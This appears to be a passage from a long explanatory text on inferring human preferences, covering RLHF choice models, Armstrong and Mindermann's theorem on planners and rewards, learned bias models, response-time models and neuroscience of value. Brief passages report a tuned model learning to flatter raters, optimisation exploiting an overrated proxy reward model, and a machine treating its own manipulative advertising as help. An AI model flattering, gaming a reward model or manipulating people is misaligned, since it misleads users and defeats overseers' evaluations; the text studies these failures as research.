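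The reward also has to supply less of the behavior than in inverse reinforcement learning. The language model can already write a recipe or a polite refusal, and tuning mainly makes some of its existing behaviors more common. Lambert adds that developers judge RLHF by how well the tuned model performs and rarely check whether the reward matches anyone's values. They often measure performance by asking more people to compare answers. A model that has learned to flatter will do well on such a test, so part of the method's apparent success may come from using the same choice model in both training and evaluation.

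Flattery, neglected minority preferences and undetected errors are all failures of the choice model, because the formula attributes to an answer's quality what came from the rater's vanity, the number of raters who share a preference, or the rater's ignorance. Richer formulas could separate these influences, given the right data. But even if a formula includes a term for agreement with the rater, someone must still decide whether to treat that agreement as a bias, since some people do want encouragement, for example before an exam.

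Other failures would remain even if raters followed the formula perfectly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a large reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth, and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. As they optimised a language model against a small reward model, the small model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell. The optimisation had found answers that the small model overrated because its training data included too few like them. More comparisons delay this problem, but a better account of human psychology would not reduce it.

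## Can the model of choice be learned from behaviour instead of assumed?

A designer could have the learner infer a person's biases from data along with their rewards, rather than build biases into the choice model one at a time. The learner would use a flexible planner, such as a neural network that can represent many ways of turning wants into actions. In many other parts of machine learning, networks now learn what engineers used to specify by hand.

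The model of choice cannot be learned from behaviour alone. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that any behaviour is compatible with every possible reward function, and argued that preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a planner p and a reward function R. The planner takes any reward function and returns a policy, so p(R) = π, where π gives the person's action in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. As in the easy goal inference problem, the learner knows π completely and only has to split it into p and R.

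For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. One such planner returns π no matter which reward function it receives, which proves the theorem.

Suppose a canteen offers fruit, cake or no dessert, and a customer takes the cake every day. The customer's friends think the customer would rather have fruit but gives in to temptation. Their account could be split into a reward function and a planner. The reward function values fruit at 1, cake at 0 and no dessert at −1. The planner adds 2 to the value of cake and then takes the option with the highest total, which is cake at 2. The table compares this account with four others that also predict cake every day.

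| Account | How the planner chooses | Fruit | Cake | No dessert | What a machine maximising this reward would serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The friends' account | Adds 2 to cake, then takes the highest | 1 | 0 | −1 | Fruit |
| Indifferent planner | Takes cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | 0 | Anything |
| Greedy planner | Takes the highest immediate reward | 0 | 1 | 0 | Cake |
| Anti-greedy planner | Takes the lowest immediate reward | 0 | −1 | 0 | Anything but cake |
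| The friends' account, reversed | Flips the sign of every reward, then adds 2 to cake and takes the highest | −1 | 0 | 1 | No dessert |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy accounts *degenerate*. Under the indifferent account, the customer wants nothing and takes the cake from routine. Under the greedy account, the customer wants to do exactly what they do, so they never make a mistake. Under the anti-greedy account, the customer hates whatever they do and does it every time. The last row reverses both parts of the friends' account, which leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. A machine that relied on it would withhold dessert, which is the worst outcome if the friends are right.

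Watching the customer in other places doesn't help. In the gym example, a second set of circumstances ruled out the strange rewards because the learner kept its model of planning fixed. Here, every account can be extended to any number of situations. The greedy account only has to assign a reward of 1 to whatever the customer does in each situation and 0 to everything else. An observer who starts 70% confident in the friends' account and 30% confident in the greedy one will be just as confident in each after 1,000 cakes, since both accounts predicted every cake. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that claims about what ought to be do not follow from claims about what is.

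Compromise offers limited protection. Suppose the machine can serve only fruit or cake, and knows only that each is worth between −1 and 1 to the customer. If it always serves fruit, it could lose up to 2 a day, because the customer may value cake at 1 and fruit at −1. Choosing by coin toss reduces the worst average loss to 1 a day. Tom Everitt and colleagues had earlier proved that no policy can guarantee a loss below half the largest possible loss.

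### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

When several theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an account by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. One short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", turns any account that fits the person into their policy, so no such account can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. A program for the policy needs only a few more lines to produce any of the three degenerate accounts. For the greedy one, those lines define a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does and a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. All three are therefore about as simple as an explanation of the person's behaviour can be.

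The reversed account differs from the friends' account by only two minus signs, and minimising is no harder to program than maximising, so the two programs are almost the same length.

These results depend on the programming language used to measure simplicity. Someone could design a language in which a single symbol stands for the correct account, which would make that account the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their proofs to languages in which the conversions above are short. They think the conversions are short in any reasonable language, but "reasonable" has no agreed definition.

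Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not rule out the indifferent planner, because it runs about as fast as the policy. Penalising complexity only in the planner favours the greedy account, and penalising it only in the reward favours the indifferent one. A rule that the planner and the reward must be equally complex would exclude all three, but it would allow mixtures, such as modelling a person as indifferent on weekdays and greedy at weekends.

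### What remains a conjecture

The proofs show that some bad explanations are close to the simplest, but not that the *reasonable* explanation, which matches people's judgements about one another's rationality, is longer than those. Length matters because, under the usual simplicity prior, each additional bit of program halves an explanation's probability. The learner would be almost certain of the reasonable explanation if it were 100 bits shorter than every rival, and would practically rule it out if it were 100 bits longer than even one of them.

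Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the reasonable account is not close to the shortest. They cannot state this formally, because a formal definition of "reasonable" would probably solve the original problem. One of their arguments is that human biases are very detailed. In a study of anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases has to include the size of every such effect.

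Another argument is that people disagree about what counts as a bias. One study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational choice in a famous puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one answer. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to separate wants from mistakes.

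The argument from detail is weaker than it looks. The difference between chocolate and wine affects what people do, so a program for the policy has to include it too. The reasonable account needs extra length only to mark which effects are biases, and this might be very little. In physics, a list of every event fits the evidence as well as the real laws do, but physicists can reject the list because the laws are much shorter. If brains store wants in one place and plan with them in another, the shortest program for behaviour might copy that division, and simplicity would then favour the reasonable account too. But brains may not be divided like this, or may be divided in several ways. The conjecture is plausible but unproved, and the reversed account remains a problem even if the conjecture is false.

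### Bob the smoker

The theorem matters more because some rival explanations are less odd than a customer who hates everything they do. Bob, the smoker who would not quit even with an effective treatment, is a more ordinary case. Steinhardt and Evans suggest that he may be in denial about the health effects, or may think that he would start again whatever happened. The theory that he values smoking and the theory that he is addicted can then make the same predictions in many situations. Steinhardt and Evans argue that standard IRL would not find his true values even with data from an infinite series of random hypothetical situations.

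People choose between the two theories by drawing on their experience of addiction and their sense of what others generally value. Steinhardt and Evans doubt that this knowledge is easy to turn into formal assumptions. They also argue that an assistant would not be paternalistic if it avoided encouraging Bob to smoke. Bob may not value smoking, so the assistant would not be imposing someone else's values on him.

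Bob is an extreme case by design. Many real smokers try to quit, pay for treatment or ask friends to hide their cigarettes, and a learner could use these actions as evidence. It would still have to assume that they reveal more about what a smoker wants than smoking does.

The choice of explanation becomes more dangerous when the machine can influence the person. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss manipulative advertisements. Suppose a machine shows someone such an advertisement and they buy the product. They may be rational and really want the product after seeing it advertised, or the advertisement may have disrupted their planning without changing what they want. Both explanations fit everything the person does, with or without the advertisement. A machine that uses the first explanation will count its manipulation as help.

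### Training a planner on simulated people

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, knew about the theorem and tested whether a few weak assumptions could make learning possible. They simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. To model how these people planned, they used a *value iteration network*, a neural network whose layers imitate the steps of an exact planning calculation. It takes a map and a set of rewards and gives a probability for each move. The researchers could adjust the network alone, the rewards alone, or both at once.

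They assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, so they used one network for all the grids. This still allows the reversed account, so they added one of two further assumptions:

- **Some rewards are known.** The learner sees the true rewards in 7,000 grids and trains the planner on them. It then keeps the planner fixed and infers the rewards in 1,000 new grids.
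- **People are close to optimal.** The learner knows none of the rewards. It first trains the network to imitate a perfect planner, and then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour. Starting from a perfect planner makes it unlikely to end up with one that seeks the worst outcome.

The simulated people were either perfect planners or had one of five biases: naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounting, short-sightedness, or too much or too little confidence that their moves would work. The researchers also made a noisy version of each of these six types by adding Boltzmann noise. They scored each method with a regret test, giving its inferred rewards to a perfect planner and measuring how much of the maximum true reward the planner collected. The table averages the results over the six types without noise and the six with it.

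| What the learner assumed about planning | People without noise | Noisy people | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People plan perfectly | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| People follow the Boltzmann rule | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learned planner, people close to optimal | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Learned planner, neither extra assumption | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Without either extra assumption, the learned rewards were practically worthless, as the theorem suggests. With one of them, learning the planner beat both standard models on average. But much of this advantage came from not having to know in advance whether people were noisy. A learner that assumed perfect planning for people without noise and the Boltzmann rule for noisy people would also have scored about 86%. Shah and colleagues suspect that assuming perfect planning did well for people without noise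 because anyone who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, whatever their bias.

The benefit was clearest for noisy hyperbolic discounters. With some rewards known, the learner collected about 99% of the available reward for them, compared with about 76% under the Boltzmann rule.

The network caused more error than the biases did. When the simulated person planned perfectly, an exact planning calculation collected 98% of the reward, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. The exact calculation modelled none of the five biases, yet it also beat the learned planners on every biased type without noise. For naive discounters, for example, it collected 96%, while the planner trained on known rewards collected 91%. But the exact calculation failed badly with some of the noisy types, collecting only 9% when the person was a perfect planner with Boltzmann noise. Shah and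 colleagues concluded that designers need a middle ground between flexible learning and relying on what is already known about human biases.

The experiment also shows that predictive accuracy can be a misleading way to choose between methods. The researchers changed the walls and then tested how well each method predicted moves. For perfect planners, the network trained without either extra assumption was the most accurate, with 72% of moves correct, but its inferred rewards were the worst and almost useless. The exact calculation inferred the best rewards but predicted only 26% of moves correctly, partly because several moves are often equally good.

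In an interview with Daniel Filan, Shah said that knowing some of the rewards had helped much less than expected, and called that version of the method unrealistic in practice. Filan suggested a partial solution from economics, which is to pay people in lottery tickets. For someone who maximises expected utility, two tickets should be worth exactly twice as much as one, so researchers would know the reward up to scale. This is less reliable if people choose as prospect theory describes, because they don't treat a doubled probability as twice as good.

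Shah had also come to think that a choice model mainly has to give every action a reasonable probability and make better actions more likely. The Boltzmann rule already does this, although it handles habitual mistakes poorly.

### Learning a few numbers instead

Later work has often learned only part of the planner from behaviour. For example, Jacob et al. estimate computation budgets, and SC-AIRL estimates planning depths. Both methods assume that people plan sensibly up to these limits, which rules out the anti-greedy planner.

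Even one unknown parameter in the model of choice makes the reward harder to infer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies several experts who share a reward function but discount the future at different, unknown rates. Not knowing the rates enlarges the set of rewards that fit the experts' behaviour. The paper's two algorithms find a shared reward and a discount rate for each expert that together reproduce the experts' behaviour, and the learned reward generalised across several domains. The assumption of a shared reward is plausible for surgeons performing the same operation, but much less so for people choosing how to spend their weekends.

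*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used language models in place of people and gave them personas with specified priorities, so the researchers knew the intended preferences. Fitting the preferences and the decision errors together predicted new choices better than assuming that the models acted optimally on the intended preferences, and better than keeping those preferences fixed and estimating only how precisely the models chose. But even though the researchers knew the intended preferences, they could not tell which part of the fit was the preference, so the better predictions do not establish that the models' preferences differed from the ones in their instructions. The paper notes that the apparent difference may instead come from the way the models turned instructions into choices, from tasks that did not separate the priorities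 well, or from errors in the assumed choice model.

These methods also don't usually allow for people changing as they gain experience. Abdel Sadek and colleagues list several earlier attempts to learn how people fall short of the optimum, and point out that all of them assume the person's policy stays fixed. A method that assumes this may wrongly treat someone's early inexperience as a lasting bias.

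### Assumptions that people already share

People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this but point out that their theorem applies to people too, so people who reach similar conclusions from behaviour must share assumptions they did not learn by observing it. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set of them, with enough data, would be enough to infer what a person wants. Armstrong's essay on regret, *Normative assumptions*, defines them as assumptions that distinguish between two accounts of a person when both predict the same policy. Since no observation can confirm such an assumption, Armstrong regards it as part of the definition of what the person wants, not as a way of discovering it.

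People seem to share an assumption that others choose rationally, at least in simple cases. In the experiment with bundles of sweets that Liu and colleagues repeated with GPT-4o, people's rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of two models that assume a nearly rational chooser. In a version with electric shocks instead of sweets, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.93. A programmer could easily build this assumption into a machine, but the machine would then conclude that Bob values smoking. People who see Bob as addicted must be using some other assumption as well.

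Armstrong's essay considers whether expressions of regret could help a learner separate a person's preferences from their rationality. In its example, someone has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone, and says they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the iPhone. If the learner assumes that stated regret is accurate, it can conclude that they prefer the sword. It can't yet conclude that they are rational, because they might have tried to lie about their preference and failed. But if they also try to get the sword beforehand, a preference for simple explanations now favours the conclusion that they are good at both getting gifts and lying, since someone good at only the first takes longer to describe.

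Armstrong thinks this works only up to a point, because the meaning of stated regret depends on context. A person may say they are delighted with the iPhone because a beloved relative just gave it to them. The learner would need complicated rules about when to believe people, and simplicity helps less as those rules become more complicated. There is also a risk of building a machine that merely minimises regret.

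Another possibility is to ask people to label their own mistakes. Armstrong's companion essay on answers and emotions, also titled *Normative assumptions*, points out that these labels are more human answers. Someone who is wrong about their own prejudice may also be wrong about whether their earlier statement was accurate. If other people provide the labels, the learner is using one group's biases to assess another's.

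The essay illustrates the difficulty with three versions of an anchoring experiment. In the first, people offer more for a product after hearing a high but irrelevant number. In the second, they offer more to a seller who compliments them than to one who insults them. In the third, the compliments or insults and the buyer's decision are broadcast to the world. The behaviour is the same in all three, in that something other than the product changes the price people offer. Yet Armstrong considers the first a bias, the third perfectly rational and the second somewhere in between. The difference lies in what we think people should care about, and Armstrong expects other cultures to draw the line between bias and rationality elsewhere.

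Labels can still be useful. If people consistently describe an influence on their choices as irrelevant, a learner that treats it as a bias will at least make the same kinds of mistake as the people it serves. Armstrong suggests first teaching a machine to recognise important emotions and the stories people tell about themselves, then letting it question people and interpret their answers in those terms. In a later proposal, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*, the AI does most of the work of inferring preferences, while people supply the assumptions, definitions and method.

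Armstrong's essays include no experiments on regret or self-labelled mistakes. The closest test is by Shah and colleagues, who gave the learner known rewards. These were far better information than any self-report, because the simulated people could not be wrong about what they wanted.

Language models may have picked up many shared assumptions from human writing, including novels, advice columns and accounts of addiction. Liu and colleagues found some evidence for this in the experiment with electric shocks, where GPT-4o's rankings had a correlation of 0.87 with people's but at most 0.74 with those of the rational models. Where people departed from the rational models, GPT-4o was closer to people. It seems to have learned something about how people interpret choices that the standard formulas leave out.

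However, this evidence concerns agreement about simple choices. A harder test would use people like Bob, whose behaviour fits two explanations equally well. Researchers could compare a model's answer with what each person concludes after years of reflection, but they would have to assume that the later judgement is correct.

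## What do response times and brain measurements add to observed choices?

A learner that cannot distinguish preferences from mistakes using choices alone might do better if it also had data on how people made those choices. Researchers call these *process data*. Response times are the cheapest kind to collect, since any website can record them, and brain scans are among the most expensive.

### Why a quick choice suggests a strong preference

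In the earlier sketch of evidence accumulation, the tea drinker had one thought after another and ordered once either drink led by two. The *drift-diffusion model*, which dates from 1978, replaces these separate thoughts with a continuous flow of evidence. The balance starts at zero and moves at random, with a steady drift towards the option the person values more. The person chooses an option when the balance reaches the barrier on that option's side.

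The drift u is the difference in value between the two options. The barrier a is the amount of evidence the person requires, so cautious people have a higher one. Modellers usually fix the amount of noise at 1 and add a constant *non-decision time* for reading the question and pressing the button. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the standard results:

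P(first option) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2 × a × u))

average decision time = (a ÷ u) × tanh(a × u)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. When the options are equally good, the average time is a². The first formula is the Boltzmann rule with β = 2a, so the model predicts the same choices as before and also predicts response times. The table shows both predictions for someone with a barrier of 1. Its last column uses the paper's large-sample formulas to calculate the minimum factor by which an observer would need to increase the number of answers to estimate u equally well from choices alone.

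| Difference in value (u) | Chooses the better option | Average decision time | Answers needed without timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1 × |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 1.2 × |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1.8 × |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 6.8 × |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | 186 × |

Response times add little when preferences are weak, because the choices vary enough to be informative. They help most when preferences are strong, as with someone who almost always picks tea. If the difference in value between tea and the alternative doubles from 2 to 4, that person's choices barely change, but they decide in about half the time.

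Response times can also separate the strength of a preference from the care someone takes, which choices alone cannot do. The tea drinker in the earlier example picks drinks carefully (β = 2) and train seats in a hurry (β = 0.5), but takes the preferred option 73% of the time in both. Under this model, they choose a seat in a sixteenth of the time they take to choose a drink. From the percentages and times together, an observer can solve for u and a and find that the seat matters four times as much as the drink. This comparison requires the noise to be the same for drinks and seats, because otherwise the two values are measured on different scales.

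### Dropping the assumption about noise

The drift-diffusion model assumes that evidence fluctuates in a specific way. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) ask how much an observer can learn without such an assumption. They start from a result already known to specialists, that if the noise in people's valuations can have any shape, an observer cannot tell from choice frequencies alone which option people value more on average.

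In their example, a person chooses between 1 for sure and a 5% chance of 20, and the person's attitude to risk varies from day to day. The person takes the sure payment on 60% of days. On the other days, they tend to favour the gamble by a wider margin than they favour the sure payment on those days, so on average the gamble is worth about 0.05 more to them. An observer who assumes symmetric noise, as most standard models do, will conclude that they prefer the sure payment.

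Alós-Ferrer and colleagues then add one assumption about timing, which is that people choose faster when the difference in value at that moment is larger. The observer doesn't need to know how much faster. Suppose someone chooses x over y with probability p. Let F_x(t) be the share of their x choices that take no longer than t, and F_y(t) the same for y. The theorem states that x has at least as high an average value as y if

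F_y(t) ≤ (p ÷ (1 − p)) × F_x(t) for every time t

In other words, x has to lead at every response-time cut-off. Suppose someone orders tea on 73 mornings and coffee on 27. The observer counts the orders that took less than one second, then those that took less than two, and so on. If tea leads in every count, the observer can conclude that the person prefers tea. Coffee could have the higher average value only if the person very strongly preferred it on the few mornings they ordered it, and those orders would then have been quick.

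The gambler fails this test because their largest differences in value all favour the gamble. Their quickest choices are therefore all gambles, and the sure payment does not lead at every cut-off. The observer doesn't wrongly conclude that the gambler prefers the sure payment, but can't conclude that they prefer the gamble either. A direct comparison can never show that someone prefers the option they choose less often, because the last cut-off includes every choice.

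If the usual models are right, this caution doesn't stop the observer from identifying the better option. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that data from the drift-diffusion model, or from any model with symmetric noise and their assumption about timing, always pass the test in that option's favour. With symmetric noise, response times also reveal preferences between options that were never offered together. Roughly, someone who picks tea over juice slowly and tea over water quickly likes juice more than water. Because choices and times both vary, comparing average times can give the wrong answer. The observer has to compare particular percentiles instead, chosen according to how often the person picked tea in each case.

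The theorem removes an assumption about noise but keeps one about bias, namely that the average value driving someone's choices is their preference. If a craving makes cigarettes more attractive every time, it becomes part of that average, and a smoker who reaches for the packet without hesitation easily passes the test for preferring to smoke. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that impulses can complicate the link between speed and preference. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem therefore still applies, since an observer who measures response times still has to decide what the quick choices mean.

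### Timing the raters

AI researchers became interested in response times because a rater's pick between two answers shows little about how strongly the rater prefers it. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* considers a shop that repeatedly shows customers a product they can buy or skip. Most people skip nearly everything, so a skip alone hardly distinguishes a product they dislike from one they almost bought, but a slow skip suggests that they almost bought it.

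Its method scores each choice as 1 for the first option and −1 for the second. By the two formulas, the average score divided by the average decision time equals u ÷ a. A learner can calculate this ratio for many pairs of options and fit the weights of the options' features by ordinary linear regression, which is fast enough to use during a conversation.

The researchers tested the method on three datasets of real choices and response times. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant, then let a learner question a simulated copy of that person for a limited time and recommend the option it judged best. The learner that used timing consistently made fewer wrong recommendations than one that used only choices, and it did about as well when it didn't know the non-decision time. Asking mainly about close comparisons worked less well, partly because people take longest to answer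 those questions.

The simulated participants followed the model exactly, so these results show how much response times help when people behave as the model assumes. Real raters also get distracted, and the paper lists unreliable timing in online crowdsourcing as a limitation. Long texts also take longer to read, so a rater who spends two minutes comparing a pair of essays may still have a very strong preference.

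Later work tries to make the approach practical for large reward models. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) proposes a training method in which small errors in the response-time model don't bias the learned reward. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times as a proxy for preference strength, because a reward model that learns strengths as well as rankings should generalise better. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies models that adapt to a new person from a few examples in the prompt, without retraining. It proves that such a model cannot adapt to every possible person from binary choices alone, and that response times remove this obstacle if people follow the drift-diffusion model.

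Timing may also help when raters disagree. In the earlier example, 60% of raters mildly preferred short answers (by 2) and 40% badly needed detailed ones (by 5), and the pooled reward wrongly favoured short answers. In the drift-diffusion model, the raters who need detail decide in about half the time, so their speed indicates how much they care. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) aims to estimate the group's average strength of preference from one choice and one response time per rater. Simply dividing the group's average score by its average time would still favour short answers by 0.2 in the example, even though detailed ones are better by 0.8.

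An average of this kind treats speed as comparable between people. If the minority answered quickly only because they read fast or took less care, the learner would give their wishes too much weight. Similarly, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that applying their theorem to a population requires an assumption about how speed relates to value in different people. This assumption plays the same role as the utilitarian assumption that units of well-being are comparable between people.

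### Predicting choices from brain activity

Response times can be measured only when someone makes a choice, but brain activity might reveal what people would choose even when they are not choosing. This would help where choice data are missing or unreliable. *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* (Smith, Bernheim and colleagues, 2014) tested whether this is feasible. Volunteers in a scanner looked at pictures of snack foods and later chose between pairs of them. The researchers fitted a model relating the brain responses to the choices, then used it to predict choices between foods that had not been used to fit it. The predictions were better than chance, and accurate enough that the researchers considered the approach feasible.

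Even if a brain scan can predict choices, it may not be useful, because people who can be scanned can usually say what they like. Suppose that asking predicts a person's choice 80% of the time, a scan predicts it 60% of the time, and the two methods' errors are independent. When they disagree, the odds favour the person's answer by 8 to 3, so the scan never changes the prediction. The scan would help only if the observer could tell which answers were doubtful, or if the person couldn't or wouldn't answer honestly.

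Brain signals have sometimes predicted other people's behaviour better than the scanned participants' own answers did. Berns and Moore (2012) scanned 27 adolescents while they listened to songs by little-known artists, then added up the songs' sales over the next three years. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, correlated with sales, while the listeners' own ratings did not. This doesn't show that the scans captured the listeners' own preferences better than their ratings did, because the songs they rated highly may have been the ones they liked.

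A deeper limit on decoding preferences this way is that researchers train the decoder on choices, so it learns to recognise the brain activity that precedes choosing something. If the person chose by mistake, the decoder learns to predict the mistake, and a more accurate scanner would not correct this.

### The dispute over value signals

A scan would be more informative if the activity of some group of neurons reflected how much the person values each option. Researchers have looked for such a signal mainly in the *orbitofrontal cortex*, a region just above the eyes. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded from neurons there in monkeys that were choosing between different amounts of two juices. If a monkey is indifferent between one drop of grape juice and three of apple juice, it values grape juice three times as much per drop. Measured this way, the value of the juice the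 monkey chose was tracked by the activity of some neurons, whichever juice it was.

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, dispute the usual conclusion from such findings. They accept that the activity of many neurons varies with value, but not that those neurons exist to encode it. An animal also pays more attention to a juice it likes and prepares to drink it more eagerly, so a neuron that tracked attention or preparation would appear to track value. An animal could also learn directly which action to take in each situation, without assigning values to the options. Its choices would still be orderly, and an economist could still describe them with a value function, even though its brain didn't compute one.

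Experiments that interfere with neurons provide better evidence than correlations. In 2020, Ballesta, Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues passed weak electric currents through the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys while they considered an offer. This shifted the monkeys' choices as if the offer had become more valuable, while stronger currents made their choices more erratic. The first effect is hard to explain if activity in the region is only a by-product of choosing. It shows that the region influences the comparison, but it doesn't show that its neurons encode only value.

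Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, point out that animals can manage without the orbitofrontal cortex when they have already experienced the options' values directly. They describe an alternative theory in which the region represents the structure of a task, such as what leads to what, and the animal can use that structure to predict several things, including value. If so, the region would matter most when an animal has to work out the value of something new.

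Even if neurons encode value, the signal may be difficult to use. Kennerley, Behrens and Wallis found that many neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex encoded the value of the chosen option, but some fired more for better options and others fired less, so averaging across the population made the signal disappear. Brain scanners measure the combined activity of many neurons and could miss a code like this. Neurons in one prefrontal region, the orbitofrontal cortex, also encoded value relative to the monkey's recent choices. The same reading could therefore indicate an ordinary option after poor recent choices or a good option after better recent choices, whereas a reward function needs a scale that stays the same.

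Fox and Loewenstein approach the dispute through theories of learning. Critics of value signals often favour *policy-gradient* models, in which the learner stores no values and simply becomes more likely to repeat actions that turned out well. Fox and Loewenstein reply that the learner still has to judge how well an action turned out. The basic update makes this explicit:

direction of change in the policy = average of Q(s, a) × (the change that would make action a more likely in state s)

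Q(s, a) is the value of the action, including later rewards. In the gym example, the session has a reward of −8, and feeling fit one step later has a reward of 10, or 9 after discounting. A learner that responded only to the immediate reward would give up the gym. A learner keeps going only if it credits the visit with its full value, −8 + 9 = 1. It can then discard this number, in which case an experimenter looking for a permanent store of values would not find one. In many experiments, each choice leads straight to a reward, so reward and value are the same and the results can't distinguish them.

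Fox and Loewenstein also think the dispute should focus instead on what sort of evaluation the brain performs when the assumptions behind the standard notion of value fail. Those assumptions are that people discount exponentially, are neutral about risk and can see everything relevant about their situation. Without them, a value function in the usual sense need not exist. The procrastinator from earlier sections, for example, values finishing the paper differently depending on how far away the work is, so a neural signal recorded today would not measure the value she puts on it tomorrow.

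### When wanting and liking come apart

Even without a complete value signal, neural evidence can help us learn about preferences by showing that something went wrong in the process of choosing. The best-known example is research by Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson on *dopamine*, a chemical messenger that many people associate with pleasure. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter. Rats that have lost almost all their dopamine stop seeking food and will starve if left alone, but they still lick their lips if someone puts sugar in their mouths. Mice with unusually high dopamine work harder for sweet food but don't show more signs of pleasure when they get it.

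Berridge and Robinson concluded that *wanting* something, in the sense of being drawn to it, depends on different brain processes from *liking* it. Actions follow wanting, so an observer who infers a reward function from behaviour may be measuring how strongly something attracts a person, even if they no longer enjoy it.

Bernheim and Rangel built an economic theory of addiction on this kind of evidence in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004). In their account, the brain normally learns to forecast how large a reward will be from the cues that precede it. Addictive drugs act directly on this forecasting system, so it comes to predict far more reward than the drug delivers. In a *cold* mode, a person weighs the consequences and chooses what they prefer. A cue such as a familiar bar can trigger a *hot* mode, in which the person takes the drug regardless of their preferences.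 People know this about themselves, and in the cold mode they can avoid the cues or enter treatment.

Suppose someone who is trying to stop drinking meets friends in a bar. On 80% of evenings the cues there trigger the hot mode and they drink, and on the other 20% they order lemonade. A learner that uses the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 infers that a drink has 1.39 more utility for them than a lemonade. In Bernheim and Rangel's model, only the lemonade orders are evidence about their preferences, and they show that the person would rather not drink. If the person also pays for a taxi to a café across town to avoid the bar, that is further evidence that they would rather not drink. An assistant ordering for them would therefore choose a drink under the Boltzmann rule and a lemonade under Bernheim and Rangel's model.

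The neuroscience gives a reason for disregarding the drinks that doesn't depend on disapproving of alcohol, which is that a system meant to forecast reward is faulty if it consistently overestimates it. But this reason assumes that forecasting reward is the system's job and that people would want it done accurately. That assumption is easy to accept for cocaine but less clear for a mountaineer who is drawn back to the summits, suffers most of the way up and would not give up climbing for anything. Wanting without liking can be a malfunction or a vocation, and an observer could not tell which from the dopamine.

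The theory also doesn't identify individual hot moments. A former addict might occasionally decide, after calm reflection, to have a drink at a wedding. Distinguishing that drink from the ones in the bar would require measurements that researchers can't take outside a laboratory, so in practice an assistant would have to rely on cues and on what the person did to avoid them.

### Does economics need the brain?

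Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer reject this whole line of argument in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). They argue that economic models make predictions only about choices. In their view, saying that someone maximises utility describes consistent choices, not what happens in the person's head, so no brain scan could refute it. They also hold that economists use "welfare" to mean what people would choose for themselves, and that deciding people would be happier if they chose differently is a job for a therapist.

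Gul and Pesendorfer disagree with Bernheim and Rangel about American tourists in London who look left, step off the kerb and are hit by a car coming from the right. Bernheim and Rangel say this is clearly a mistake, since nobody thinks the tourists enjoy looking left. Gul and Pesendorfer reply that standard economics never implied they did. An economist would describe the options as the tourists saw them, and those options did not include being hit by a car. Beliefs and constraints can thus explain many apparent mistakes without neuroscience, as with the walk to the closed café.

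They can treat addiction similarly. Someone who pays for a taxi to avoid a bar has made a choice, and an economist can represent it as a preference for fewer available temptations. This is a strength of their position, because that choice is probably better evidence about the drinker than any brain scan currently available.

Colin Camerer, one of the economists who worked on the snack-food study, has replied that evidence about the brain can point to influences on choice that economists would otherwise miss, and so improve their predictions. The response-time results support his general point even by Gul and Pesendorfer's standard, because they improve predictions about choices. Under a strong assumption about noise, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues can predict exactly how often someone will choose juice over water from how often, and how quickly, that person chose each drink over tea. So far,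 there is better evidence that response times improve predictions about choices than that brain scans do.

The argument about welfare is harder to apply to a machine. An economist can record that the drinker drinks in bars and also pays to avoid them, without deciding which choice to follow, but an assistant booking the drinker's evening has to act on one or the other. If it gives priority to the taxi because the drinker chose it calmly, it is using a rule about which choices count, and Gul and Pesendorfer's definition of welfare doesn't provide one.

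## Could a model of the whole brain replace a psychological one?

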